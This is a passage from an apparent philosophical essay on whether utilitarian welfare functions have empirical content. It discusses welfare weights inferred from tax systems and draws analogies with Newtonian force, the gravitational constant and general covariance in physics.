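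Health researchers also use trade-offs between people, for example by asking how many people we would have to cure of a mild illness to do as much good as curing one person of a serious one. This gives a scale without lotteries, but it assumes that the good done to different people adds up, which is what Harsanyi was trying to prove. We could also choose a pleasure scale and ask how much pleasure a given achievement is worth. That works only if the value of pleasure doesn't depend on how much someone has achieved, and the two may well interact.

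A more promising method is to rank changes directly. We ask whether it would be better for someone to go from 0 to 36 or from 36 to 100, without mentioning risk or anybody else. If going from 0 to x is as good as going from x to 100, then x is halfway. We can repeat the question to find the quarter points, and so on. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider this the most general method because it doesn't assume that welfare adds up over time, across people or across different goods.

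If people can answer consistently, Sen's question has content after all. Suppose almost everyone says that the change from 36 to 100 is the larger gain, even after allowing for diminishing returns, but still prefers 36 for certain to the gamble. We would then have some reason to say that they dislike risk and that Harsanyi's rule gives priority to the worse off. But the answers might only confirm what everybody already accepts, such as that €100 helps a hungry person more than a rich one. Many scales are compatible with that, and Greaves would then be right that we can choose among them.

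Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) answer Sen while keeping the idea of an independent measure. They start with a utilitarian ranking of outcomes that involve no risk. They prove that if this ranking can be extended to lotteries under the theorem's conditions, the utilities it adds must be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. The example of the two outcomes shows why a mismatch causes trouble. Adding the original welfare levels puts (100, 0) first, while adding their square roots puts (36, 36) first, so the two sums can't represent the same overall ranking. Greaves objects that their additional utility function is uninterpreted mathematics unless we already know what it measures. Even if we do know, a prioritarian can reject their starting point, because she denies that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare.

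Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest another defense of utilitarianism, which assumes that we can measure welfare. Together, the theorem and impartiality imply that the same attitude to risk is correct for everybody. They think that if we have to choose one attitude for everyone, risk neutrality stands out because it treats gains and losses symmetrically. They admit it is hard to believe that everyone should have the same attitude to risk. Symmetry also isn't an especially strong reason for people to stake half their remaining years on a coin toss.

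If we accept Greaves's stipulation, prioritarians who agree with Harsanyi's premises can no longer state their view as a claim about welfare. Moore's opponents faced a similar problem when he defined duty as producing the most good, but prioritarians lose less than they did. Prioritarians can still say that it is better for two people to have 36 more years each than for one to have 100 and the other none. A person who would rather gamble for the 100 years can still disagree.

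## Inferring welfare weights from a tax system

A government setting taxes has to weigh gains to some people against losses to others, and Sumner thought utilitarianism was most useful in public policy. Economists who study taxation usually weigh these gains and losses using a social welfare function, which assigns a number to each possible state of society. They openly treat the function as a free input.

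Abram Bergson introduced the idea in 1938, and Paul Samuelson developed it in *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947). Samuelson allowed any ethical belief, whether a benevolent despot's, a misanthrope's or God's, as long as it ranked every pair of states and the rankings were transitive. An economist could then work out what followed from the belief without endorsing it.

The obvious complaint is that a function which can express any belief recommends nothing. This is true of Samuelson's general form, since a misanthrope's function may rise when everybody gets poorer. Most economists therefore use a narrower version,

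W = W(U₁, U₂, …, Uₙ),

where Uᵢ is the utility of person i, and W rises whenever somebody's utility rises and nobody's falls. Suppose two people have utilities of (5, 5), and the government could change these to (9, 2) or (5, 4). Some functions of this kind favour (9, 2) and some don't, but none favours (5, 4). That isn't much help in practice, because almost every real policy makes someone worse off. To go further, an economist has to say how much each person's gain counts.

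### Working backwards from the taxes

A welfare weight is the value that a social welfare function puts on giving a particular person one more pound. It equals the extra utility the person gets from the pound, multiplied by the rise in W for each unit of that person's utility. If W is the sum of utilities, the second number is 1 for everybody, and the weight is just the marginal utility of money. (A weight of 2 could therefore mean that the pound does twice as much good, or that it does the same amount of good to someone whose good counts double. Taxes don't reveal which, so the dispute between utilitarians and prioritarians stays open.)

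Economists normally choose the weights first and then calculate the best taxes. The inverse-optimum method instead assumes that the existing taxes are the best available and solves for the weights that would make them so. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) traces the approach to a 1977 paper by Vidar Christiansen.

The logic is easiest to follow in the derivation that Hendren (2020), in *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, gives. Imagine a tax cut of £1 for everyone who earns about y pounds a year, and define three quantities:

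- χ(y) is the welfare weight of a person who earns y.
- FE(y), the "fiscal externality", is the revenue the government loses, per person who gets the cut, because people change how much they earn. It is negative if the government gains revenue.
- g(y) = 1 + FE(y) is the full cost of giving that person £1.

Each person gains χ(y) from the tax cut. We can ignore any benefit people get from adjusting their hours, because someone who works slightly less to qualify for the cut was almost indifferent about working that last hour. But the government loses the tax on that hour's earnings, so the adjustment counts as a cost.

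Each pound of public money spent at income y therefore buys χ(y)/g(y) units of social welfare. If it bought more at one income than at another, the government could raise welfare by moving money between them, and the taxes wouldn't be optimal. So for some constant κ,

χ(y) = κ g(y) at every income y.

Only the ratios between weights matter, so we can set κ to 1, which makes the weights equal the costs. If taxes had no effect on behaviour, giving anyone a pound would cost a pound, and the existing taxes could be optimal only if everybody had the same weight.

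The cost g(y) reflects how people respond to taxes, whether or not the taxes are good. It measures anyone's values only if we also assume that the government chose the right taxes.

### What the estimates look like

Hendren used every US income tax return from 2012 and published estimates of how people's earnings respond to taxes. He found that giving $1 to people at the bottom of the income distribution costs the government about $1.15, because some of them adjust their earnings to get larger tax credits. Giving $1 to people at the top costs only about $0.65. At high incomes, the people who work more to reach the target income, and so pay extra tax, outnumber those who work less to come down to it. So the 2012 taxes were optimal only if a dollar was worth about 1.77 times as much (1.15 ÷ 0.65) in the hands of the poorest as in the hands of the richest.

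Someone with weights of her own can use these numbers to criticize the taxes. If she thinks a dollar does three times as much good at the bottom as at the top, she should want more redistribution than there was in 2012. Bergstrom and Dodds (2026) prove a general version of this in *A general theory of inverse welfare functions*. A small reform is an improvement by a person's own weights if it cuts taxes where those weights are higher than the inferred ones and raises taxes where they are lower, with any surplus or shortfall shared equally.

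The weights can also be applied to questions other than tax. Average US household income rose by about $18,300 between 1979 and 2012, mostly because of gains near the top. Hendren calculates that if the government had used taxes to spread the gains evenly, the rise would have been only about $15,000 per household.

In *Normative Judgments Implicit in the Tax System*, Isaak and Jessen (2024) simulated small tax cuts for households in a German national survey. They found that the German system is optimal if an extra euro is worth about three times as much to the poorest tenth of households as to households at the median. The weights hardly change from the middle to the top. At low and middle incomes, couples have much higher weights than singles with the same living standard, because a tax cut for poorer couples leads some better-off couples to work less, which makes the cut expensive. It would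 be odd to conclude from this that Germans care more about married people, although Isaak and Jessen suggest some reasons to favour couples, such as that two people can share what an extra euro buys.

The Netherlands is an unusually good place to compare the values of rival politicians, because before each election the main parties send detailed plans to a government research institute, the CPB, which works out their economic effects. *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties* (Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman, 2017) inferred welfare weights from the 2002 plans of four parties, ranging from the Socialist Party to the conservative-liberal VVD, using data on 29,229 employees. As expected, the two left-wing parties gave more weight to the poor and less to the rich than the two right-wing parties did. But in every party's plan the weights rose with income from the working poor to the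 middle class, then fell to nearly zero for the rich. The parties also differed much less than their speeches suggested. By one measure, the weights in three of the plans differed from those in the existing system by only 2 to 5 per cent, and the Socialist Party's by 14 per cent.

### Negative weights

The weights inferred from the existing Dutch tax system were slightly below zero for the highest earners. A negative weight means that a tax cut would more than pay for itself. Suppose a £1 tax cut leads each top earner to work enough extra hours to pay £1.10 more in tax. Then FE(y) is −1.10 and g(y) is −0.10. Each top earner gains £1, and the government gains 10p per top earner, which it can give to everyone else. Everyone could be better off, so the existing taxes are not optimal under any welfare function that values everyone's gains.

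Bourguignon and Spadaro (2008), in *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences*, turn the point into a limit on tax rates. Let ε be the elasticity of labour supply, so that if ε = 0.5, people who keep 10 per cent more of each extra euro work about 5 per cent more. Let a measure how quickly the number of people falls off as we move up the scale of earning power. If a is constant near the top, the weights there can't all be positive or zero unless the marginal tax rate t satisfies

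t ≤ (1 + 1/ε) / (a + 1 + 1/ε).

With a = 3 and ε = 0.5, the limit is 3/6, or 50 per cent. With ε = 0.1 it is 11/14, or about 79 per cent.

They applied the method to single workers in a 1995 French household survey. All the weights were positive when they counted only income taxes and benefits. When they also counted health insurance contributions, which raise marginal rates by roughly 15 percentage points, the result depended on the elasticity. The weights were still positive at 0.1, but some turned negative above about 0.35, and at 0.5 they were negative for the top 5 per cent of earners. Either the French government believed that people respond only weakly to taxes, or it was willing to tax the rich so heavily that everyone could have been better off if it had taxed them less.

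A defender of the French system can always choose the first option. Bourguignon and Spadaro prove that, under mild conditions, some elasticity is low enough to make all the weights positive, whatever the taxes are. They also mention Philippe Choné and Guy Laroque's result that any schedule of marginal rates is optimal for a government that cares only about the worst-off, given a suitable distribution of abilities. So someone who can assume any facts as well as any values can justify any taxes. But the elasticity can be measured. French studies put it at about 0.1 to 0.2 for men and 0.5 for married women, and better evidence could show that the defender's assumption is wrong.

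Some tax systems don't fit any welfare weights, even negative ones. Bergstrom and Dodds show that this typically happens when people differ in fewer ways than the government can tax them. Suppose people differ only in earning ability, but the government taxes both their earnings and their savings. The weights can vary only with ability, and the same weights would have to fit both sets of tax rates. In a standard model of this kind, often no weights can justify the tax on savings, even if the government wants some people to be worse off.

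### Whether inferred weights are anyone's values

When the method does produce positive weights, they can't be evidence that the taxes are good, because the economist chose the weights to make the taxes optimal. The Footian Procedure, which ranks outcomes to match a moral theory's verdicts, has the same limitation.

Lockwood and Weinzierl, in *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, applied the method to US taxes from 1979 to 2010 and concluded that it is harder to learn about values this way than economists had hoped. They take seriously the possibility that political bias keeps policy away from what society values. Jacobs and colleagues also favour a political explanation for the Dutch results. They argue that parties want the votes of the large middle class and can't stray far from the existing system if they hope to form a coalition after the election. Jacobs and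 colleagues therefore write of "political weights" instead of welfare weights. Le Grand, Ragot and Rodrigues (2025), in *The Welfare of Nations*, build politics into the social welfare function by combining different groups' views about whose welfare should count, with more weight for groups that have more political power.

One could instead add to the list of things Dutch parties cared about, and so keep the idea that they were pursuing the common good. Perhaps they thought that work gives poor people dignity, or that high earners work too hard to keep up with one another. Jacobs and colleagues discuss both possibilities, and either would change the inferred weights. But each assumption should also affect a party's other policies. For instance, a party that wants to discourage competition between high earners has a reason to support limits on their working hours, and we can check whether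 it does.

### Weights without a welfare function

In *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, Saez and Stantcheva (2013) specify the weights directly instead of deriving them from a function W. A small budget-neutral reform is desirable if total gains exceed total losses when each person's gain or loss is multiplied by their weight. The weights can depend on things unrelated to anyone's utility, such as family background or whether someone would work if there were no benefits to claim.

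Suppose we think only people from disadvantaged backgrounds deserve help, because they had to work harder to earn the same income. A tax on income can't take account of background, so we average the weights at each income. If 60 per cent of people earning £20,000 and 20 per cent of people earning £80,000 come from disadvantaged backgrounds, the weights are 0.6 and 0.2. An extra pound counts three times as much at the lower income, even if it adds the same amount to everybody's happiness.

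The approach still has content despite this flexibility. If none of the weights is negative, no small reform around the optimum can benefit everyone, just as in the standard theory. Saez and Stantcheva also prove that, at any such optimum, some fixed set of non-negative weights on people's utilities would satisfy the same conditions. So we can't tell from one tax system alone whether the government has a welfare function.

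A welfare function ranks all tax systems, but we can only use generalized weights to judge whether a small change is an improvement, and the weights may change as the taxes do. If two systems are both locally optimal, we can't use the weights to determine which is better. Saez and Stantcheva admit that this is a disadvantage, though they think most applications have only one local optimum.

*Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies* (2021) raises a more serious problem. It considers a libertarian view on which people deserve more weight the more tax they pay, and shows that no welfare function fits it. We can adapt its example to get a circle of tax changes, each of which counts as an improvement. Suppose a person who pays t in tax has a weight of 1 + 2t. Ann lives on her savings, and working is worth her earnings minus half their square,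 minus tax. If the government takes everything she earns, she doesn't work, pays nothing and gets 0. If it charges her a fixed tax of ½ instead, she earns 1 and gets 1 − ½ − ½ = 0. She is equally well off under both taxes, but her weight is 1 under the first and 2 under the second. Bob pays ¼ throughout, so his weight is 1.5.

1. While Ann faces the first tax, the government moves 0.01 from her to Bob. The weighted gain is 0.015 and the weighted loss is 0.01, so this is an improvement.
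2. It switches Ann to the fixed tax, which makes no difference to how well off she is.
3. It moves the 0.01 back. Now the gain is 0.02 and the loss is 0.015, so this is an improvement too.
4. It switches Ann back to the first tax, again without affecting her.

(Suppose any extra revenue in the meantime goes to something that affects neither of them.) The government has made two changes that each count as improvements, yet everything is as it was at the start. With a welfare function this couldn't happen, because W would have to be greater than itself. A libertarian who wants only advice about small changes to the present system might not mind, but she can't claim that a long series of such changes leads to a better result.

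### Weights in official guidance

Some government officials also use explicit weights to decide on policies other than taxes. They usually assume that the value of an extra pound to a household with income y is proportional to y^(−η), where η measures how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as income rises. This presupposes that we can compare one household's gains with another's. If a household with the median income has a weight of 1, a household with half that income has a weight of (½)^(−η) = 2^η.

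Suppose a policy is worth £100 to a household with half the median income and costs a household at the median £180.

| η | Weighted benefit | Passes if the cost is £180 | Passes if the cost is £90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £100 | No | Yes |
| 0.5 | £141 | No | Yes |
| 1 | £200 | Yes | Yes |
| 1.3 | £246 | Yes | Yes |
| 1.4 | £264 | Yes | Yes |

The policy passes if η is above about 0.85, so the form of the function doesn't determine whether it passes until we specify η.

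In Britain, the 2022 edition of the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, suggested a value of 1.3 for η. The figure rests on surveys that compare people's incomes with how happy they say they are, which is evidence a utilitarian can accept. But the same edition used an η of 1 to compare benefits at different times. It assumed that future people will be richer, so an extra pound will do them less good. It therefore discounted future benefits each year by 1.5 per cent plus η times an expected growth rate of 2 per cent. With η = 1 the rate is 3.5 per cent, and £100 in 30 years is worth about £36 today. With η = 1.3 the rate would be 4.1 per cent, and the £100 would be worth about £30. Using two values for the same quantity looks arbitrary unless there is a reason for it, such as an argument that inequality between generations matters less than inequality within one.

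In 2003, the White House budget office asked US agencies to describe a regulation's effects on different income groups separately, but did not recommend weights. This guidance was in Circular A-4, its guide for assessing regulations. In November 2023 the office revised the circular to allow weights, with η = 1.4. In January 2025 President Trump ordered it to revoke the revision and bring back the 2003 version. For the same households, the policy that costs £180 would have shown a net benefit of 84 with the 2023 weights and a net loss of 80 without them.

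### Conclusions that don't depend on the weights

If the policy costs only £90, it is worth adopting for any η of zero or more, because 2^η is then at least 1. People who disagree about how much more a pound is worth to the poor can still agree to adopt it.

They do have to agree that a pound to the poorer household isn't worth less than a pound to the median one. The Dutch parties' weights rose from the working poor to the middle class, so no η of zero or more fits them over that range. A party that valued a pound to the median household 20 per cent more than a pound to the poorer one would count the cost as £108 and reject the policy. That valuation is consistent and obeys the rule that everybody's gains count, but few politicians would want to defend it in public.

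Hendren looks for conclusions that hold for every set of positive weights, including sets that favour the middle class over the poor. Suppose a project would give a poor person $1 and cost a rich person $2. On his US estimates, the government could instead raise the rich person's taxes by $2, which would bring in 2 × $0.65 = $1.30, and give the poor person $1, which would cost $1.15. That leaves $0.15 to share between them, so both would be better off than with the project. The tax change is therefore better than the project under every set of positive weights.

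Hendren's test can't show whether the project is better than doing nothing. If the government isn't going to change the tax system, someone who gives the poor person more than twice the rich person's weight should still support the project, and someone who gives less than twice should oppose it.

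## Force and general covariance in physics

Welfare economists can't judge most projects until somebody supplies the weights, just as physicists can't make predictions with Newtonian mechanics until somebody supplies the forces. Few people would call mechanics empty, since engineers use it to build bridges and send spacecraft to Saturn. Defenders of utilitarianism can therefore argue that a free input doesn't make their theory empty either.

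Newton's second law is that the force on a body equals its mass times its acceleration (F = ma). By itself, the law fits any motion. Suppose we film a 2-kilogram parcel that drifts across a room, slows to a halt and then shoots up to the ceiling. We can work out its acceleration at each moment from the film, multiply by 2, and call the result the force. The numbers will agree with the law whatever the parcel does, much as the 1-and-0 construction agrees with almost any set of verdicts.

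In his physics lectures in the early 1960s, Richard Feynman warned students that if physicists merely defined force as mass times acceleration, they would have found out nothing. He illustrated this with a made-up quantity called "gorce", defined as the rate at which a body's position changes. We could then state a law that everything stands still unless a gorce acts on it. No observation could refute this law, because we would call any movement a gorce.

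Feynman thought that F = ma has content because forces have other properties, which we can check separately. One important property is that forces come from material things. If the parcel shoots upwards, something such as a string or a magnet must be acting on it, and we can look for it. He admitted that nobody had given a complete list of these properties, so he called F = ma an incomplete law.

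### A spring and a falling bag

We need a force law to make a prediction, that is, a rule that gives the force on a body in particular circumstances. For a body near the ground, ignoring air resistance, the rule is F = mg, where g is about 9.8 metres per second squared. Combining this with F = ma gives ma = mg, so a = g whatever the mass. A bag dropped from rest should therefore fall ½ × 9.8 × 2² = 19.6 metres in two seconds. If it falls only 12 metres in that time in a vacuum, something in the theory is wrong.

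For a spring, the rule is F = −kx, where x is how far the spring has stretched from its resting length and k is its stiffness. Together with F = ma, this implies that a bag of mass m on the spring will bounce with a period of 2π√(m/k). Mechanics doesn't supply k, but we can find it by hanging a 1-kilogram bag on the spring. If the spring stretches by 0.1 metres, k is 9.8 ÷ 0.1 = 98 newtons per metre. Each bounce should then take about 0.635 seconds, or twice as long, 1.27 seconds, with a 4-kilogram bag. We measured k while the bag was hanging still, so the bounces could turn out not to match these predictions. If the heavier bag takes 1.5 seconds, we can't choose another k to fit, because the stretch has already fixed its value.

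The historian of science Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, calls F = ma "a law-sketch or a law-schema". Physicists seldom calculate with it directly. They use mg = m d²s/dt² for a falling body, a different equation for a pendulum, and a pair of equations for two connected springs. Students may understand a chapter perfectly and still be unable to do the problems at the end, because they haven't learned which version to use. Kuhn thinks that learning to choose the right version teaches them about nature.

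Kuhn points out in *Second Thoughts on Paradigms* that physicists can also often agree on the right equation for a new device before anybody has tested it. The 1-and-0 construction doesn't help with new cases in this way, because it only lists verdicts we already have.

### Law or definition

The mathematician Henri Poincaré argued in *Science and Hypothesis* that physicists end up treating F = ma as a definition. To test the equation, we would need to measure force without relying on the equation itself. We could call two forces equal if each can hold up the same weight. But an object's weight varies slightly from place to place, and the comparison assumes that action and reaction are equal, which is another of Newton's laws.

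Poincaré also discussed a proposal to measure force by how far it stretches a thread. Suppose a pull that stretches the thread by one millimetre gives body A an acceleration of 2 and body B an acceleration of 1. If a stronger pull gives A an acceleration of 6, a pull that stretches the thread equally far should give B an acceleration of 3. This prediction could turn out to be false, so it tests the law. But no thread connects the Earth to the Sun, so for gravity and most other forces we have to go back to defining force as mass times acceleration. Poincaré concluded that no future experiment could refute the law.

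He denied that this made the law arbitrary ("Conventions, yes; arbitrary, no"), since experiments, however crude, had given physicists good reason to adopt it.

Poincaré thought that mechanics restricts motion even before we specify a force law, provided we limit what forces can depend on. He suggested the principle that a body's acceleration depends only on its own position and velocity and those of neighbouring bodies. If all the planets returned to the positions and velocities they had at some earlier moment, they would have to repeat their earlier paths. Similarly, a transitive ranking rules out some patterns of choice whatever it ranks highest.

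The restriction disappears if we can add hidden bodies. Suppose the motion of some molecules depends on more than the positions and velocities of known bodies. Poincaré showed that we can always save the principle by inventing more molecules whose positions account for the difference. A consequentializer can do much the same by redescribing outcomes.

But people can look for a hidden body. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from its predicted path, and the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause this. Observers found Neptune close to that position in 1846. Le Verrier later proposed another planet to explain a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with a new theory of gravity.

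Kuhn's example of Ohm's law shows why it matters whether we treat a formula as a law or a definition. The law is that the current through a wire equals the voltage divided by the wire's resistance. Suppose 10 volts produce a current of 2 amperes, so the resistance is 5 ohms. At 1,000 volts we expect 200 amperes but get 160. If we define resistance as voltage divided by current, it has risen to 6.25 ohms, and the law can't fail. But if we measure resistance separately, with a Wheatstone bridge circuit, and still get 5 ohms, we have found an exception to the law. The two approaches agreed about every earlier experiment, but as Kuhn notes, they lead to different research afterwards.

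Similarly, we can treat "welfare" either as a name for whatever right acts maximize or as something we can identify separately, such as pleasure minus pain.

Biologists have faced the same complaint about "the survival of the fittest", which is a tautology if the fittest are just the ones that survive. In a 1979 paper, Susan Mills and John Beatty replied that fitness is a propensity. An organism's fitness is roughly the number of offspring we should expect it to have in a given environment, which may differ from the number it actually has. If lightning kills one of two identical twins and the other has children, the twins were still equally fit. Fitness can therefore help explain who survives, although biologists have to find out which traits increase it in each environment.

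A principle can also be partly a law and partly a definition. Kuhn thought this was true of F = ma and Ohm's law, and that the balance changes over time. Scientists had to redefine "current" and "resistance" to accept Ohm's law, which is one reason it met such strong opposition.

In Physics Today (2004), the physicist Frank Wilczek asks how F = ma can be so powerful if it is "formally empty". He answers that people use it with many assumptions they don't always state. For instance, they assume that mass is never created or destroyed, and that forces between two bodies act along the line joining them. Wilczek points out that neither is quite true. This supports his answer, because an assumption can be false only if it excludes something.

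### One constant for apples and planets

Newton's law of gravitation is that two bodies attract each other with a force of

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The theory doesn't tell us what G is, and it would be just as consistent if G were twice as large. Physicists had to measure it. Henry Cavendish detected the pull between lead balls in 1798, and because we can weigh lead balls separately, the strength of the pull tells us G. Its value is about 6.674 × 10⁻¹¹ in metric units.

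Once we know G, we can calculate the Earth's mass from the acceleration of a falling apple, and then predict the Moon's acceleration. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the apple is, so it should accelerate towards the Earth at 9.8 ÷ 60² ≈ 0.0027 metres per second squared. We can check this using the Moon's distance of 384,000 kilometres and its orbital period of 27.3 days. An object moving in a circle of radius r with period T accelerates towards the centre at 4π²r/T², which for the Moon is also about 0.0027.

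The planets provide more tests. We can use the Earth's orbit to find how strongly the Sun pulls, then use that to predict how long the other planets take to orbit it. The last column shows the times calculated the same way for a rival theory in which gravity weakens with the cube of the distance instead of the square.

| Planet | Distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | Actual orbital period in years | Prediction with r² | Prediction with r³ |
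|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 (used to set the constant) | 1 (used to set the constant) |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.32 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 11.86 | 27.0 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.46 | 29.47 | 91.0 |

Both theories would fit every row perfectly if each planet could have its own constant. But if all the planets must share one constant, the Earth's orbit determines its value, and the rival theory then gets every other planet wrong.

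The orbits alone determine only the product of G and the Sun's mass, so we could double G for the solar system, halve all the masses in it, and make the same predictions. (Welfare weights are ambiguous in the same way.) Using the laboratory value of G everywhere removes this freedom and gives us a new prediction to check. That value implies that the Earth is about twice as dense on average as the rocks at its surface, so its interior must be much denser than those rocks. Studies of earthquake waves show that it is.

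### One exchange rate for pain and life

Using the same number in every case can give content to a utility function too. Suppose a utilitarian doctor thinks that a day of severe pain cancels out w days of good life. The principle that she should maximize welfare doesn't determine w.

She recommends an operation that will cause a patient 10 days of severe pain and add 30 good days to his life. This makes sense only if 10w is at most 30, so w is at most 3. She also recommends a painkiller that will spare another patient 4 days of severe pain but shorten his life by 16 good days. This makes sense only if 4w is at least 16, so w is at least 4. Each recommendation alone fits some value of w, but no value fits both.

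If she decides that w is 2, she has to withdraw the painkiller. She also commits herself to judgments about treatments she has never considered. For example, she can't recommend an injection that causes a day of severe pain and adds only one good day.

She could answer that chronic pain is worse than pain after an operation and give each its own number. That may well be true, and she can show she means it by using the same two numbers for arthritis and dentistry. But if she adds a new number whenever two recommendations conflict, she is like an astronomer who uses a separate constant for each planet.

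As a rough guide, a utility function rules something out only if it has fewer adjustable numbers than there are cases to fit. The 1-and-0 construction has an adjustable number for every outcome, so no cases are left to test it.

### Kretschmann's objection

The analogy with F = ma is about a missing input. Critics of consequentializing make a slightly different complaint, that almost any moral theory can be written as a rule to maximize something. Einstein faced a similar objection to general relativity, his theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time.

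Einstein was proud that general relativity was generally covariant, meaning that its equations hold in every coordinate system, however we label places and times. In earlier theories, the usual equations held only in special coordinates, such as those of an observer who isn't accelerating. Einstein thought general covariance showed that all states of motion are equivalent. In 1917 the German physicist Erich Kretschmann objected that, with enough ingenuity, we can write any theory of space and time in generally covariant form.

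A simple case shows how. A puck slides at a steady speed on frictionless ice beside a railway. If x is its position on the ice, its acceleration is zero:

d²x/dt² = 0.

A passenger on a train accelerating at 2 metres per second squared measures the puck's position from her seat. If the train started from rest level with the point where x = 0, she gets X = x − t², and so d²X/dt² = −2. The original equation is false in her coordinates. But we can replace it with

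d²X/dt² + Γ = 0,

where Γ is 0 for measurements from the ice and 2 for measurements from the train. Now the same equation holds in both. If we let Γ take other values, it also holds for trains with any other acceleration.

Rewriting the equation hasn't changed how the puck moves or made the train equivalent to the ice. We can still identify unaccelerated observers, but now as the ones for whom Γ is 0 instead of the ones for whom the simple equation is true. In *General covariance, gauge theories, and the Kretschmann objection*, Norton rewrites the whole of special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory, which leaves out gravity, in the same way. He replaces its formula for intervals in space and time with one that works in all coordinates, and adds a condition that spacetime is flat.

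Similarly, when we rewrote the ban on promise-breaking, we kept the special importance of one's own promises by making it part of the agent-relative rankings.

Einstein could hardly reject Kretschmann's argument, because it relied on his own premise that we only ever observe coincidences, such as a pointer meeting a mark on a scale. Relabeling places and times doesn't change which things meet, so any theory keeps all its observable content when we rewrite it. Similarly, if only verdicts matter in ethics, as Dreier holds, rewriting a moral theory loses nothing that matters, because the theory keeps all its verdicts.

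Norton uses a joke example to explain what the objection does and doesn't establish. Suppose we want the formula E = mc² to appear in Newtonian mechanics. A body of mass m and speed v has kinetic energy ½mv². If we define E as twice the kinetic energy and write c for the body's speed, then E = mc² is true. For example, a 2-kilogram body moving at 3 metres per second has a kinetic energy of 9 joules, so E is 18 joules, which matches 2 × 3².

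We could always have got the formula into the theory somehow, so we learn nothing about the world from having done it. But now that we have said what E and c mean, the formula expresses a fact about kinetic energy. Norton thinks the same is true of general covariance. Requiring a theory to have *some* generally covariant version rules nothing out, but the equations of any particular version, with a fixed interpretation, do mean something. Finding a utility function for every moral view differs in the same way from holding a view with a particular utility function.

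### Einstein's reply

In 1918 Einstein accepted Kretschmann's point but argued that general covariance was still useful for choosing between theories. If two theories fit the evidence, he said, we should prefer the one that is simpler in its generally covariant form. He thought Newton's theory of gravity would be so clumsy in this form that nobody would want to use it.

Einstein was too confident that Newtonian gravity would be unusable in generally covariant form. Élie Cartan in 1923 and Kurt Friedrichs in 1927 found generally covariant versions that were quite usable, though more complicated than general relativity. But Einstein's reply was still good, because it replaced a test that every theory can pass with a comparison in which some theories do worse than others.

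A consequentialist could make the same reply, that we should prefer whichever moral theory is simplest when written as a ranking of outcomes. This test strongly favors Bentham's theory, which ranks outcomes by pleasure minus pain, over an absolute ban on promise-breaking, which needs a separate ranking for each person and each time.

But the consequentialist has chosen the form that suits her theory. If we write both theories as duties, "never break a promise" is about as simple as "always maximize happiness". She would need a reason to think that rankings of outcomes are the right form for comparing moral theories, and her opponents deny that they are. Einstein's choice of form was open to question too, but he didn't have to rely on simplicity alone, because his theory also gave the right orbit for Mercury.

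### What a theory treats as fixed

Einstein soon had a better objection to the older theories. Pooley (2015) explains in *Background Independence, Diffeomorphism Invariance, and the Meaning of Coordinates* that by the early 1920s Einstein was objecting that space in those theories affects matter but nothing affects space. In general relativity, matter both responds to the geometry of spacetime and changes it.

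Writing special relativity in a generally covariant form doesn't remove this difference, because the theory's spacetime is still flat however matter is distributed. In the 1960s the physicist James Anderson used this to define "absolute objects", structures that are the same in every situation a theory allows, apart from differences in how we describe them. The geometry of spacetime is an absolute object in special relativity but not in general relativity.

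A precise definition has been hard to find. *Absolute Objects and Counterexamples* discusses several problem cases. In one, space has the same curvature everywhere and matter never affects it, but the theory allows different amounts of curvature. The geometry therefore isn't the same in every situation and doesn't count as absolute, though it seems just as fixed as flat space. Another is a cloud of dust in general relativity. In any small region, we can choose coordinates in which the dust is at rest, so its flow counts as the same in every situation, even though gravity affects it.

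Physicists have also tried to distinguish the theories by their actions, the quantities from which we can derive a theory's equations. But *General Relativity and Background Independence* (Vassallo 2026) describes how Rafael Sorkin derived a theory with flat spacetime from a generally covariant action by adding a field that keeps spacetime flat. In 2022 Laurent Freidel and Nicholas Teh proposed a stricter test to exclude such constructions, and in 2025 Ward Struyve argued that some theories with a fixed background can pass this test too.

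*Background-Independence* (2011) suggests that looking for a purely formal test is a mistake. It argues that theories can depend on a fixed background to varying degrees, and that the degree depends partly on which differences between solutions we consider physically real. Vassallo likewise recommends using background independence to compare theories rather than requiring it of every good theory.

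We can compare moral theories in the same way, by asking what stays fixed when the agent or the situation changes. Bentham's theory and the consequentialized ban both require people to choose the highest-ranked outcome. But in Bentham's theory an hour of a given pleasure counts the same whoever feels it and whoever is choosing, while under the ban, how much a broken promise counts depends on who is choosing and when.

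### Measurements and moral judgements

Some comparisons between ethics and science come from the ethical literature. Brown compared "the good" to phlogiston. Baumann, in *Going Algorithmic*, compares consequentializing to the recipes some philosophers of science use to try to produce a rival to any theory that fits the same observations. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross wrote that the moral convictions of thoughtful people are the data of ethics, just as sense-perceptions are the data of science. These writers don't draw the parallels with F = ma, the gravitational constant and general covariance, and Poincaré, Kuhn and Norton were writing about science.

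All these parallels have the same weakness. If we predict that a spring will take 1.27 seconds to bounce and it takes 1.5, we have made a mistake somewhere, and changing our minds won't change the measurement. If the doctor sets w at 2 and dislikes what follows for the painkiller, it is less clear what has gone wrong. Her earlier recommendations conflicted with each other, but she had no independent way to decide which to give up.

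Laboratories have disagreed about G too. Some careful measurements differ by about 0.05 per cent, more than their stated margins of error allow. Physicists conclude that at least one of the experiments contains an undetected mistake. If one doctor thinks w is 2 and another thinks it is 3, must one of them be mistaken?

Measurement may answer part of the question. We could ask patients who have had severe pain how many days of good life they would give up to avoid another day of it. On a desire theory of welfare, their answers would be good evidence about w, at least for them. A hedonist would want to know how bad the pain felt. But we couldn't learn from the survey whether the desire theorist or the hedonist is right about welfare, or whether we ought to maximize welfare.

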